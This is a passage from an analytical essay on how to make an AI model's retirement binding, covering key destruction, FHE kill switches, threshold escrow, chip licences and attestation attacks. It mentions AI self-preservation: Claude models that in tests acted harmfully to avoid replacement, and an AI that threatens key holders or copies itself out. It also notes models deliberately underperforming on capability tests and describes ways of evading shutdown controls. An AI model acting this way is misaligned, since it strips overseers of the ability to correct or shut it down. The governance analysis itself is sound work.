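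Todd later withdrew his account of the ceremony, pending answers to his questions about the software. okTurtles (2016), a blog critical of Zcash, called the promise that one honest participant would keep the setup safe "security theater". It later added that Zcash had got rid of this kind of setup.

A ceremony for an AI model would have to begin when the module creates the master key, because witnesses who saw only the erasure couldn't tell whether someone had copied the key years earlier. They could watch a new module generate the key with export and backup disabled, then seal the module. On the retirement date, they could watch the erasure, destroy the hardware, and confirm that an encrypted backup of the model no longer loads. If the module worked as designed and nobody had tampered with it, they would have good evidence that the master key was gone, but they still wouldn't know whether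 a server had saved the data key.

Zcash's guarantee, which requires only one honest participant, is hard to apply to a model. Nobody needed the Zcash private key after the ceremony, but a model's key is needed every time a server starts. If six people each held an essential piece of that key, all six would have to help with every restart, and losing one piece would make the model unusable before its retirement date. If each piece had a 1% chance of being lost each year, the yearly risk of this would be about 6%.

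### Plaintext while the model runs

Even if the operator kept no stray key, every running replica holds the decrypted weights in memory for as long as the model is in service. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so an operator with 100 replicas has 100 plaintext copies on about 1,300 processors. An administrator with enough access could write the memory of a single replica to disk, creating a plaintext checkpoint that works without any key.

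Switching a replica off soon clears its memory, but someone may have copied the memory beforehand. Trusted execution environments would make such copying harder, though an owner with physical access may be able to defeat them. Chandramouli and Hibbard's advice is little help against copying from memory because it concerns data on storage devices that an organisation is disposing of, especially storage that keeps its contents without power.

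Another approach is to make the weights useless without a key. *Preventing AI Misuse*, a forum post, reviews four attempts from 2020 and 2021, all on small image classifiers. One, DeepLock, encrypts every parameter, and decrypting them more than doubled the model's prediction time. A commenter on the post objected that the decrypted weights must still be in memory at some point, and so couldn't see what the method offered beyond encrypting the weights when they were not in use.

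Another of the four avoids decryption. The researchers used a secret key to shuffle the pixels within small blocks of each image, then trained a classifier on the shuffled images. Users only had to shuffle their own images in the same way, so the weights could stay unchanged. The classifier was 94.7% accurate with the right key and 25.8% accurate with a wrong one. But an attacker with just 2% of the training images could raise the accuracy by 20 percentage points through further training. An operator retiring its own model would probably have all the training data, so it could recover much more accuracy.

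### Running the model without decrypting it

Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the plaintext altogether. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without the key, and the result decrypts to the right answer. Additions and multiplications are enough for any computation, including a language model's.

A scheme published by Marten van Dijk and colleagues in 2010 shows how this is possible. The key is a secret odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, the sender picks random whole numbers r and q, keeping r small, and computes

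c = m + 2r + pq

To decrypt c, the key holder divides it by p and looks at the remainder. An odd remainder means 1, and an even one means 0. With p = 101, for example, 712 and 512 are both encryptions of 1, because they leave remainders of 5 and 7. Someone who doesn't know p can multiply them to get 364,544, which leaves a remainder of 35. That is odd, so the product decrypts to 1, which is 1 × 1.

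The remainders grow with each multiplication. Multiplying the result by 712 again should give 35 × 5 = 175, but this is more than 101, so the remainder becomes 74. Because 74 is even, the answer comes out as 0 instead of 1. Real systems use far larger numbers, and they have to refresh their encrypted values before the error gets too large. This step, called bootstrapping, is one reason homomorphic encryption is slow.

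*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a forum post, proposes training and running an advanced AI entirely under this kind of encryption. Custodians would each hold a share of the key, and a minimum number of them would have to cooperate for anyone to send the system a readable question or get a readable answer. The program that combines the shares would run under indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides how a program works without changing what it does, so nobody would see the whole key. The custodians would monitor the system and destroy enough shares to make the key unrecoverable if its behaviour turned dangerous. For example, if any five of nine shares were enough to use the key, they would have to destroy five.

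This approach is attractive for scheduled retirement because no plaintext copy of the weights would ever exist. Anyone who copied a server's memory would get only encrypted numbers, and the custodians could destroy their key shares on the agreed date without having to judge whether the model was misbehaving.

Commenters were mostly unconvinced. One argued that people are the weak point because they can't supervise a system without seeing its decrypted output, and the post's author agreed. Another thought that a physical off switch with keys for several people would work nearly as well. This commenter added that an AI could get around either arrangement by exploiting a hardware flaw, threatening the key holders or persuading someone to share its source code. The author replied that destroying the shares makes the weights unusable to anyone, whereas a thief could still use them if only the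 power were cut.

That reply is stronger for retirement than for the emergency the post describes, since an off switch doesn't stop an operator from turning the model back on. The replies about stolen source code are less reassuring, because an operator that keeps its training code and data can train the model again without encryption.

The author also concedes that the scheme would need too much computation to compete with ordinary AI, and recent measurements support this. *Cachemir* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, a small model with eight billion parameters, takes 1.61 minutes to generate each token (word fragment) under homomorphic encryption on a GPU, the usual processor for such models. If the model normally produces 100 tokens a second for one user, a reasonable round figure, encryption makes it nearly 10,000 times slower. A 300-token answer would take about eight hours instead of three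 seconds.

Reading a prompt is faster because the computer can process its tokens together. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) presents THEMIS, which runs a 128-token input through the same model on one NVIDIA H100. THEMIS is 4.51 times as fast as an earlier method that took 1,651.9 seconds, so it needs about 366 seconds. Adding processors does not always help. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports that an earlier system, Cerium, ran more slowly on eight GPUs than on four in a workstation with limited bandwidth between them.

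These figures probably understate how much a kill switch would slow the model. THEMIS protects the user's prompt from the company running the model, and *Cachemir* spends much of its time multiplying encrypted numbers by unencrypted ones, which suggests that its weights are in plaintext too. A kill switch has to encrypt the weights as well, and multiplying two encrypted numbers generally takes more computation. The trillion-parameter model is also 125 times the size of Llama-3-8B. If the time per token grew in proportion, each token would take more than three hours.

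Training would be harder still. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. At THEMIS's speed, running that much text through the eight-billion-parameter version once would take one GPU about 1.4 million years, not counting the work of adjusting the weights. An operator could avoid this by training in plaintext and encrypting the finished model, but it would then have had a plaintext copy before encryption.

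## Can an outside custodian stop the operator from restarting it?

Erasing every copy of a model's encryption key makes the model permanently unusable. Under escrow, the model survives, but the operator needs an outside custodian's agreement to run it again. How firmly this binds the operator depends on what the custodian holds and on who can persuade or force the custodian to give it up.

### Weights, key or share

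In the simplest arrangement, the operator gives the custodian the weights and erases its own copies. The custodian can check the file against a published hash and load the model to confirm that it works. But the custodian then has to guard a readable copy for years, and could run the model itself.

The operator could instead encrypt the weights, keep the encrypted file, and give the custodian the only key. Neither could then run the model without the other, and a thief would need to steal both the file and the key. The custodian should test the key on the actual file at the start, because otherwise a faulty key might go unnoticed for years.

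If a single custodian holds the key, one bribe or court order is enough to release the model. A threshold scheme reduces this risk by splitting the key among several custodians, so that a set number of them must cooperate to use it.

### Escrow that restores a service

Companies already sell escrow for software, and some now sell it for AI, but their customers want protection against losing a service. Codekeeper's vendor page *AI escrow* describes a contract between an AI provider, its users and Codekeeper. The provider's models, prompts and workflows go into a vault every day, and the users receive them in cases such as insolvency, discontinued support or a serious breach of contract. Codekeeper gives the example of Builder.ai, whose insolvency left customers trying to keep their apps running.

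Codekeeper also lists a model's retirement among the events its product protects against. Commercial escrow is therefore designed to undo the effects of retirement, and under ordinary terms retirement might count as discontinued support and trigger a release. Customers can't deposit the weights of a model that someone else hosts, so their vaults mostly hold what they have built around it, but a provider could deposit its own weights.

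An operator that wanted to bind itself would have to rewrite these terms so that insolvency led to destruction of the deposit instead of its release, and discontinued support was no longer a release condition. The contract would also need someone with a reason to enforce it. In commercial escrow, the provider objects if the custodian releases the deposit too early, and the users object if the custodian wrongly withholds it. After a retirement, the operator and its former customers may both want the model back, as they did with GPT-4o. The agreement therefore has to include a party that would lose from a restart, such as a regulator or a rival that made a concession in return for the retirement.

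### Splitting a key nine ways

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

His alternative uses a polynomial. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. To split a secret number D so that any k holders can recover it, the person splitting it picks random coefficients and forms

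q(x) = D + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

Holder 1 receives q(1), holder 2 receives q(2), and so on. Any k holders can work out the polynomial and read off q(0), which is D. All arithmetic is modulo a prime p larger than both D and the number of holders.

For a five-of-nine scheme the polynomial has degree 4. Take p = 13, a secret of 7, and the polynomial q(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x² + 5x³ + x⁴. The nine shares are 5, 12, 3, 3, 9, 3, 4, 3 and 2. If the first five custodians cooperate, they can compute

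D = 5q(1) − 10q(2) + 10q(3) − 5q(4) + q(5) = 25 − 120 + 30 − 15 + 9 = −71

and −71 is 7 modulo 13. Any other five custodians get the same answer with different multipliers.

Suppose the fifth custodian refuses. The other four know only that D = 11 + q(5) modulo 13. The missing share could be any of 13 numbers, and each gives a different D, so the four have learned nothing about the secret. A real scheme uses a prime large enough for a 256-bit key, but the reasoning is the same. Unlike the time locks, the split is safe even against a quantum computer, because the four shares don't contain the information needed to recover the secret.

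Shamir recommends setting n = 2k − 1, which gives nine custodians for a threshold of five. The key then survives the loss of any four shares, and a thief who steals four learns nothing. Restarting the model requires the consent of five custodians. If five destroy their shares, only four are left, and nobody can recover the key. But Shamir counts a share as deleted only when its custodian has made it inaccessible even to himself. Destroying shares therefore still relies on custodians keeping their promises, though it works even if four of the nine don't.

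The scheme doesn't specify who creates the key, and an operator that creates it could keep a copy, as with the time-lock puzzle. The custodians can instead generate a key pair jointly, as drand's members did, but the operator could still save the symmetric key that encrypts the weights.

Rebuilding the key can also give the operator permanent access. If five custodians agree to one week of research and send the operator their shares, it can keep the key and use it at any later time. Shamir imagined executives with magnetic cards and a signing machine that would rebuild the key, use it once and destroy it. The custodians would do better to decrypt the model on a machine they control.

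### How independent are the custodians?

Suppose each of the nine custodians has a 0.1 probability of giving way at some point during the escrow, and that they do so independently. The probability that at least five give way is

P = Σ C(9, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9⁹⁻ʲ, for j = 5 to 9

where C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose j custodians from nine. This comes to about 0.09%, or one in 1,100, compared with 10% for a single custodian.

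This protection weakens over time. If each custodian instead has a 0.1 chance of giving up its share each year, and leaked shares stay useful, then each has a 41% chance of doing so within five years, and the chance that at least five do rises to about 29%. Replacing the shares regularly, as Shamir recommends and drand does, reduces this risk. With new shares every year, an attacker has to obtain five in the same year, and the five-year risk falls to about 0.4%, provided the other custodians erase their old shares.

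The custodians' independence matters even more. Suppose three countries have three custodians each, and each government can compel everyone in its territory. Any two governments can then obtain six shares. If each government acts with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the chance that at least two do is 2.8%, about 31 times the original figure. If five custodians are in the same country or have the same parent company, a single court order could be enough.

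Shamir described deliberately giving some people more power, for example by giving a company president three shares, a vice-president two and an ordinary executive one. Shared ownership also gives some people more power, even if nobody planned it.

Ronin, a blockchain network linked to the game Axie Infinity, required signatures from five of its nine validators, the parties that approved transactions, to move funds. In March 2022 an attacker stole funds after taking control of four Ronin validators and a fifth linked to the Axie DAO, an organisation associated with the game (Fortune, 2022). Ronin's *Community Alert* explains how the fifth signature became available. In November 2021 the Axie DAO let Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, sign transactions on its behalf during a period of heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so once the attacker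 was inside Sky Mavis's systems, they could get the DAO's signature too.

Ronin's validators used separate signing keys rather than Shamir's shares, but either system would have the same weakness. The attacker needed approvals from five of the nine validators, and could get even the fifth through one company's systems. Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user failed to withdraw money. A secret restart of an AI model might produce no such warning.

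Sky Mavis responded by raising the requirement to eight of nine. For a retired model, this would make collusion much harder but accidental loss much more likely. If each custodian has a 1% chance per year of losing its share, the chance of losing the key over ten years is about 0.07% with a threshold of five and 21% with a threshold of eight. That may not matter to an operator that never wants the model back, but one that has promised researchers access should probably keep the lower threshold and put more effort into choosing unrelated custodians.

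### Ways around the custodian

An operator that kept a plaintext copy of the weights can restart the model despite escrow, just as it could despite key destruction. Holding the weights or the key doesn't let the custodians detect such a copy.

The operator may also be able to change the terms, because the parties to an escrow contract can usually amend it. Codekeeper lets providers and users choose their own release conditions, which is reasonable when they are the only ones affected. But if the only parties to a retirement agreement are the operator and a friendly custodian, they can later agree to bring the release date forward. A threshold scheme gives some protection because five holders must still cooperate to rebuild the key, even if the contract changes. It helps if people who want the model to stay retired chose some of those holders.

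If the operator becomes insolvent, an administrator who never promised to keep the model retired may find that the encrypted model is one of the few valuable things left to repay creditors. A clause requiring the key to be destroyed if the company fails might deal with this, but a court could refuse to enforce a clause that wipes out an asset just as creditors need it. Destroying the key on a fixed date is safer, provided the date comes before the insolvency. A solvent operator can also be bought by a company with different plans, or can buy a custodian.

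Compulsion is harder to guard against. Even a custodian that has promised to refuse every request is unlikely to accept heavy fines or prison to protect somebody else's retirement plan. Commercial fees wouldn't fund much resistance either. Codekeeper charges from $599 a month, or about $72,000 over ten years, which would cover little of a serious court case. Spreading the shares across countries slows a government down, although governments can cooperate. The main advantage of destruction over even careful custody is that a custodian that has already destroyed its share has nothing to hand over.

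The risk from theft depends most on which arrangement the operator chose. A thief who breaks into a custodian holding plaintext weights gets a working model, while stealing one share, or even four, yields nothing useful. If one custodian is breached, the others should still change their shares.

With escrow, the technical cost c in the inequality V > c + qL is the effort or money needed to win over or coerce enough custodians, unless using a kept copy would take less. That amount is hard to estimate in advance, and it can fall to almost nothing if the custodians come to agree with the operator that the model should return.

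### Reasons to leave a way back

The best-known argument for keeping old models is Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*. On November 4, 2025, to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors", the company promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and every model it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It said the cost of keeping models available to the public grows roughly in proportion to their number, but called keeping the files a "small and low-cost first step".

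Anthropic gives four reasons to worry about retiring models. Some users value a particular model even after a more capable one replaces it. Researchers can still learn from past models, especially by comparing them with newer ones. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced when they had no other recourse, so promising to preserve models might make such behaviour less likely. Most speculatively, a model might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

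The research argument is the strongest of these for a model withdrawn because it behaved badly, since transcripts can't show how it would have answered a question nobody asked. Another reason is that the retirement may be a mistake. The operator may later find that the suspected flaw was in the surrounding software, or that the replacement is worse at something important. Escrow allows the model to be restored in either case without leaving that decision to the operator alone.

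Under its pledge, Anthropic keeps the weights itself and wants to remain able to make past models available again, so the arrangement is not escrow. The pledge also includes no provision for who would look after the weights if the company ceased to exist. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether Anthropic still has the weights, although cryptographic proofs that it holds the files could help.

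A bill in the US House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), would make preservation a legal duty in some cases. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if their operators offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order an operator to restrict or shut down such a system after a "covered incident". Examples include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or causing at least ten deaths through behaviour its developer or operator did not intend.

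After any such order, the operator would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its operating records). The text sets no end date for this duty and does not list deletion among the actions for an order. The penalty for violating these provisions is up to $20 million a day. If destroying the weights counted as a violation on every day afterwards, penalties could reach $600 million in the first 30 days.

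Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January.

If the bill did pass, it could conflict with automatic destruction. Suppose a key is due for erasure on Friday and the order arrives on Wednesday. The operator would break the law unless it could stop the erasure, but being able to stop it would mean the operator was never firmly bound to the retirement. A threshold scheme handles this better, because the custodians can postpone destroying their shares while the operator remains locked out. The bill requires the weights to survive but doesn't say that the operator must be able to run them. It doesn't appear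 to affect a model that the operator destroyed before any order.

The bill would not give Homeland Security direct access to developers' servers, Anadolu Agency reports. Unless someone arranged outside custody, the preserved weights would presumably stay with the company the government had just told to stop using them. Under the bill, the department would also consider rules that let services that depend on a dangerous system move to an earlier version, which would give operators another reason to keep retired models ready to run.

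### When keeping the weights is the danger

In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that Anthropic has a considerable case for preserving model weights, but argues that the company left out an important reason against it. Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, and he thinks these tests are unreliable, partly because a capable model might deliberately perform badly. People have also kept discovering new abilities in models months after deployment.

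Häggström then imagines that a widely used Claude model turns out to be extremely dangerous, perhaps because it can help build biological weapons or improve itself. Anthropic would have to shut it down quickly. If Anthropic also kept the weights, an outsider could steal them, or the model or a related one could copy them out of the company. If the danger were severe enough, he thinks keeping them could be "unacceptably reckless" and Anthropic should break its promise. He believes such a situation is plausible, so he concludes that Anthropic shouldn't have made the promise.

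He also rejects preserving weights as a way to keep models from resisting shutdown. He thinks that if people need a policy to avoid provoking an AI into dangerous behaviour, they should not have deployed it at all.

The argument is strongest against keeping a readable copy on the developer's own network. A five-of-nine scheme with an encrypted file stored offline would remove much of the risk of theft, and a model that nobody is running can't easily copy itself out. But the remaining risk still matters if a leak could do enough harm. If a leak would cause $100 billion of damage, a 0.09% chance of one means an expected loss of $90 million, which valuable safety research might justify. At the 2.8% figure for three governments, the expected loss is $2.8 billion. The research that justifies keeping the weights also requires decrypting them, which exposes them again.

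Destroying weights and keeping them both risk a permanent mistake, since nobody can restore destroyed weights or recall leaked ones. The AI Kill Switch Act would preserve the models involved in the worst incidents, which are also the ones Häggström's argument for destruction covers best. He doesn't claim that every old model should be destroyed, and his argument gives little reason to destroy one whose abilities are already freely available elsewhere.

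A commenter on Häggström's post suggests a compromise in which researchers would study the dangerous model in an offline, high-security facility, then permanently delete it on a set date. Governments have tried something similar with smallpox.

### The smallpox stocks

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. The last known stocks of the live virus are in two authorised repositories, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory in the Novosibirsk region. According to Grant's *WHO punts on smallpox*, WHO originally meant to dispose of both stocks in 1993.

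That date passed, and in 1996 the Assembly set another. It has repeatedly postponed destruction since then to allow more research on treatments and vaccines, according to Forbes' *Will Destruction Of Smallpox Virus Get Postponed Again?* The World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorised "further, temporary, retention" because the research would not be finished that year. It said the work should be time-limited and left the new destruction date for later. In 2006 the member states couldn't agree on a date. In 2011 the United States and Russia supported a five-year delay, while Iran led the opposition, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Can Keep Smallpox* (2011). The Assembly settled on a three-year delay. It repeated that the stocks should be destroyed after "crucial research", according to CIDRAP News' *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction* (2011).

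The research has continued, and in November 2024 an advisory committee recommended that both laboratories keep working on new antiviral drugs, according to a WHO progress report. When inspectors visited the Atlanta repository in April and May 2026, 33 years after the original disposal date, they found no problems that needed immediate correction, WHO reports. The custody seems to have been careful, but the scheduled destruction has not happened.

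One reason is that the custodians had their own interest in the outcome. The United States and Russia held the virus and were also the main opponents of destroying it. Each has a complete stock, so either country can preserve the virus by keeping its own. In a five-of-nine scheme, no single custodian could preserve a model this way.

The default was also to keep the virus, since the stocks stayed where they were whenever the Assembly failed to agree. Custodians of a model could reverse this default with a standing instruction to destroy their shares on a fixed date. A deadlock would then lead to the shares being destroyed, and the model would stay recoverable only if at least five custodians kept theirs.

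Changing the default wouldn't help if the custodians all found the case for delay convincing. The United States and Russia long resisted destroying their smallpox stocks, partly in case the virus still existed elsewhere, according to Reuters' *WHO delays decision on smallpox virus destruction* (2006). An operator could similarly argue that defenders would want to test their protections against the original of a dangerous model in case a stolen copy is in circulation. Since nobody can rule out a stolen copy, that reason never expires. Iran replied in 2011 that scientists could make vaccines and drugs without the live virus, and that the stocks might fall into the wrong hands. Similarly, defenders could study a model's saved transcripts, or a weaker related model, and let the weights be deleted. Custodians would probably find it easier to agree on which research justifies a delay, and how long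 it may last, before they receive their shares than a week before the deletion date.

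## Can chips refuse to run a model after its licence expires?

Custodians can hold a model's weights or its key, but running a large model also takes specialised processors, which are expensive and much harder to copy than a file. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has an unexpired permit from an outside authority. Onni Aarne and colleagues and, separately, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed this in January 2024 to make stolen or smuggled chips useless and to let regulators cut off dangerous development. Licensing needs a large addition before it can retire a single model.

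### How a licence works

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a minimal version that a manufacturer might add to chips it has already sold. It would do so by updating their firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its hardware. The licence is a small file with three fields: the number of clock cycles the chip may run, the identity number of that particular chip, and a number for the licence itself. A regulator signs the file with its private key. The chip then works through a loop:

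1. When it starts, the chip checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware, then looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks the regulator's signature, using a public key stored in the firmware. It also checks that the licence names this chip, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records its number and adds the allowance to a meter. If no licence passes, the chip asks for one and does no other work.
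4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. At an assumed speed of 1.7 billion cycles a second, a chip would use these up in about 6.8 days. The owner can request licences by email and load them by hand, so the chip needs no internet connection.

The record of used licences has to be kept in memory that the owner can't restore to an earlier state. Ordinary flash memory is a poor choice because an owner could save its contents before using a licence and put them back afterwards. Petrie suggests using spare one-time fuses, which are tiny links that a chip can burn but never restore. Chips already use such fuses to record the oldest firmware version they may run. He guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds left over.

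O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a simple way for a chip to count licences by burning one fuse for each. If a chip has 100 spare fuses and a working life of five years, each licence must last about 18 days. With 20 fuses, each licence must last three months. Restarts use up fuses faster, because in Petrie's design a chip loses its unused allowance when it powers off. A chip that restarted every week would use up 100 fuses in less than two years.

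Long licences make a retirement date imprecise. If an 18-day licence starts the day before the retirement date, the chip can keep running for 17 days after it. The regulator could issue smaller licences near the end, but these would still have no expiry date. Each licence permits a fixed amount of work, so an operator can make it last twice as long by halving the chip's clock speed, and an unused licence stays valid indefinitely.

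Petrie describes a fallback for chips without secure memory that would suit retirement better. Each time the chip starts, it generates a random number, which the owner sends to the regulator. The regulator signs a permission that includes that number, so an old permission won't work again. After the retirement date, the regulator stops signing permissions.

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. From Nvidia's documentation, it appeared to him that the H100, a widely used AI chip, already had the main security features, but he could not tell how much secure memory was free. Intel's On Demand service already requires customers to buy licences to unlock some chip functions. However, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the readiness of controls built into AI hardware as low,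 which on its scale means that even working prototypes are missing.

### Cheating one chip or thousands

Petrie worries most about attacks that an owner could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips, and several of these need no physical access.

The worst risk is a leaked signing key, because anyone with the regulator's private key could issue licences for every chip in the world. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or perhaps from two-thirds of an approved group, which resembles the threshold schemes custodians can use. The manufacturer's key is just as sensitive, because a thief or a bribed employee could use it to sign firmware that never checks for a licence.

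Firmware attacks also spread easily. The signature check blocks altered firmware, but it accepts versions from before licensing existed because their signatures are genuine. The chip has to burn a fuse to block these versions, and the regulator needs a signed report from the chip confirming that it did. If the manufacturer releases a version with a serious flaw, owners can keep using it on any chip that has not yet blocked it.

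An owner could also try to run thousands of chips on a single licence by changing their identity numbers to match, so each chip's number has to be permanent.

Stockpiling licences takes no technical skill. An owner who receives one of Petrie's example licences every week and uses only half of them has 26 spare after a year, enough to run the chip for about six months. Petrie proposes that regulators ask for signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

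Tampering with the meter usually means working on each chip by hand, for example by interfering with the wires that carry the readings. To defend against this, Petrie proposes taking several readings, comparing them, and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree. Attacks on the halting mechanism could be physical or exploit software, depending on how the manufacturer builds it.

Petrie accepts that a firmware-only design is open to physical attack, but notes that these attacks might need expensive equipment and could be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) rates the firmware version's tamper resistance as low. Petrie's argument is still reasonable for training a frontier model, because a developer would have to defeat the licence on a very large number of chips.

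### Thirteen chips are enough

That argument fails for a retired model. The one-terabyte model in the key destruction example needs only 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. An operator that wanted to restart it for its own staff would have to tamper with just those 13 chips, and a well-equipped laboratory could work on them without time pressure.

The operator probably wouldn't need to tamper with any chips, because a licence controls a chip and the weights can run on any other suitable one. Thirteen unlicensed processors would cost $390,000 at an assumed $30,000 each, far less than the $20 million that bringing the model back is worth in the earlier example. The operator could also rent them. O'Gara and colleagues warn that manufacturers keep adding to the stock of chips without licence controls, which makes any later scheme easier to avoid.

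Licensing also can't single out the retired model. If a regulator stopped issuing licences to the operator on the retirement date, the operator's current models would stop along with the old one, but if it kept issuing them, the old model could still run.

A chip could in principle check which model it is loading. A list of forbidden hashes would not catch a slightly altered copy. A list of permitted hashes would be harder to evade, but somebody would have to approve every new model and every fine-tuned version, and check that none was a slightly altered copy of the retired model. The list would also not stop the retired model from running on chips that don't check it.

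### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already tried to make chips recognise and restrict one kind of work, mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In 2021 miners were buying its gaming cards, and gamers couldn't find any. That February, Nvidia's announcement *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* said that software for the new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. The company said the card, its firmware and the driver (the software that lets a computer use the card) checked one another to prevent anyone from removing the limit.

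Within weeks, Nvidia released a test driver that accidentally included internal development code, which removed the limit on mining speed on some machines. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but users had already copied it. The company then released revised cards, but later in 2021 mining programs reached about 70% of full speed on them. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored nearly full speed. Earlier that year, hackers who had broken into Nvidia demanded that it remove the limiter. They also leaked two of its code-signing certificates, which other criminals used to make malware look like genuine Nvidia software.

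The limiter slowed many miners for a while, and Petrie argues that licensing would be simpler because the chip doesn't have to tell one kind of work from another. But a chip that enforced a model's retirement would have to distinguish that model from others. This is harder than detecting Ethereum mining, because a retired model and its replacement may perform the same sequence of multiplications on different numbers. An AI company could also spend far more than the people who defeated the limiter, who wanted ordinary mining income and had no access to Nvidia's designs.

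### Locking the weights to approved hardware

A better approach is to control the key that decrypts the weights and use a chip's trusted execution environment to keep it from the machine's owner.

The operator stores only encrypted weights, and a custodian holds the key that decrypts them. When a server starts, its protected area creates a new pair of keys and sends the custodian a signed report, called a device attestation, containing the public key and a hash of the loaded program. The custodian checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hash matches a program outsiders have inspected. If both checks pass and the retirement date has not arrived, the custodian encrypts the weights' key with the server's public key. The operator passes this message to the server but can't read it. The program then decrypts the weights inside the protected area and answers requests without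 ever writing the weights out. On the retirement date, the custodian erases the weights' key.

If the hardware works as intended, this solves the main problem with Perlman's Ephemerizer and ordinary key destruction, which is that the operator's server receives the key in readable form and can save it. It also prevents the operator from running the model on other chips, because they can't read the weights.

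Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a related idea called model locking, in which chips encrypt the weights during training and an oversight body decides where they can be decrypted. They say it would restrict outsiders but not the original developer, who could still run the model internally. To enforce retirement, the oversight body would also have to refuse the developer's decryption requests after the retirement date. The model would have to be trained under the lock, so that the developer never has an unencrypted copy of the weights.

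Chips that refuse to run a model after its licence expires are some way off. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that model locking will take one to five years of research, and Barnett and colleagues put models that run only on specific hardware in their lowest readiness category.

### A clock the operator can't hold back

The custodian can use its own clock to check the date whenever a server starts. But a server that started the day before retirement still has the key and could run for months. The program inside it must therefore stop by itself, which requires access to the current time.

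A chip can't rely on the computer's own clock, because the operator can set it back. A signed time signal from outside isn't enough either, because the operator can record a genuine signal from before the retirement date and replay it to the server later. This is true even of the satellite services O'Gara and colleagues mention, such as Galileo's authenticated signal, which are harder to fake than ordinary GPS. Signatures from drand, the public network used for time locks, have the same weakness. A signature for a given round proves that the round's time has arrived, but the operator can withhold all later signatures.

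The holder of a time-locked file wants to prove that enough time has passed. A retirement lock has to confirm that the date has not passed yet, so the operator has every reason to supply old evidence. The program must therefore require evidence that could not have been produced earlier. It can do this by sending the custodian a new random number and requiring a signed reply that contains both that number and the current time.

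The program would repeat this at intervals and stop if no valid reply arrived. If it measured the intervals by time, it would again depend on an untrustworthy clock, since an operator might slow or pause the machine. With Petrie's meter, the program can count work instead. If each reply allowed a replica to produce 10 million tokens, that allowance would last about 83 minutes at 2,000 tokens a second. Slowing the machine wouldn't get the operator any extra tokens, and 100 replicas could produce at most a billion tokens in total after the custodian stopped replying.

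With shorter allowances, a model stops closer to its scheduled retirement, but a custodian outage is more likely to interrupt ordinary service. If the custodian were offline for two hours, every replica would stop. Several custodians could share the job, provided enough of them were always available. The operator would also have to connect its servers to the outside world, at least indirectly, which conflicts with the strict isolation that some security experts recommend for valuable models.

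### Attacks on the memory bus

The arrangement works only if the machine's owner cannot read what is inside the protected area. In 2025, three research teams showed that an attacker with physical access could read protected data in some of the most widely used versions. Each team placed a small device between a server's processor and its main memory, where it could observe or interfere with the encrypted data passing between them.

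| Attack (2025) | Reported equipment cost | Memory type | What was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | DDR4 | Protected memory on Intel and AMD servers, which attackers could read or alter |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | An Intel key that signs device attestations |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Keys from Intel and AMD servers, including Intel attestation keys |

The attacks work because these processors encrypt the same data in the same memory location identically each time, and they can't always detect when the memory has returned an old value. An early version of Intel's system had stronger checks but could protect only a few hundred megabytes. Intel relaxed the checks to cover the much larger memory that modern servers use.

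TEE.fail matters most for AI because DDR5 is the newer kind of memory, and the attack worked on fully updated machines. It also undermined Nvidia's confidential-computing system, which relies on the main processor as well as the graphics chip. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can make an unprotected machine appear protected.

A custodian that received such a report would see a valid signature and the hash of an approved program, and would send the decryption key. The operator could then save the key and decrypt the weights whenever it liked. It would need to save the key only once, on one machine, at any time while the model was in service. If the manufacturer later discovered the theft and cancelled the stolen attestation key, the operator would still have the key to the weights.

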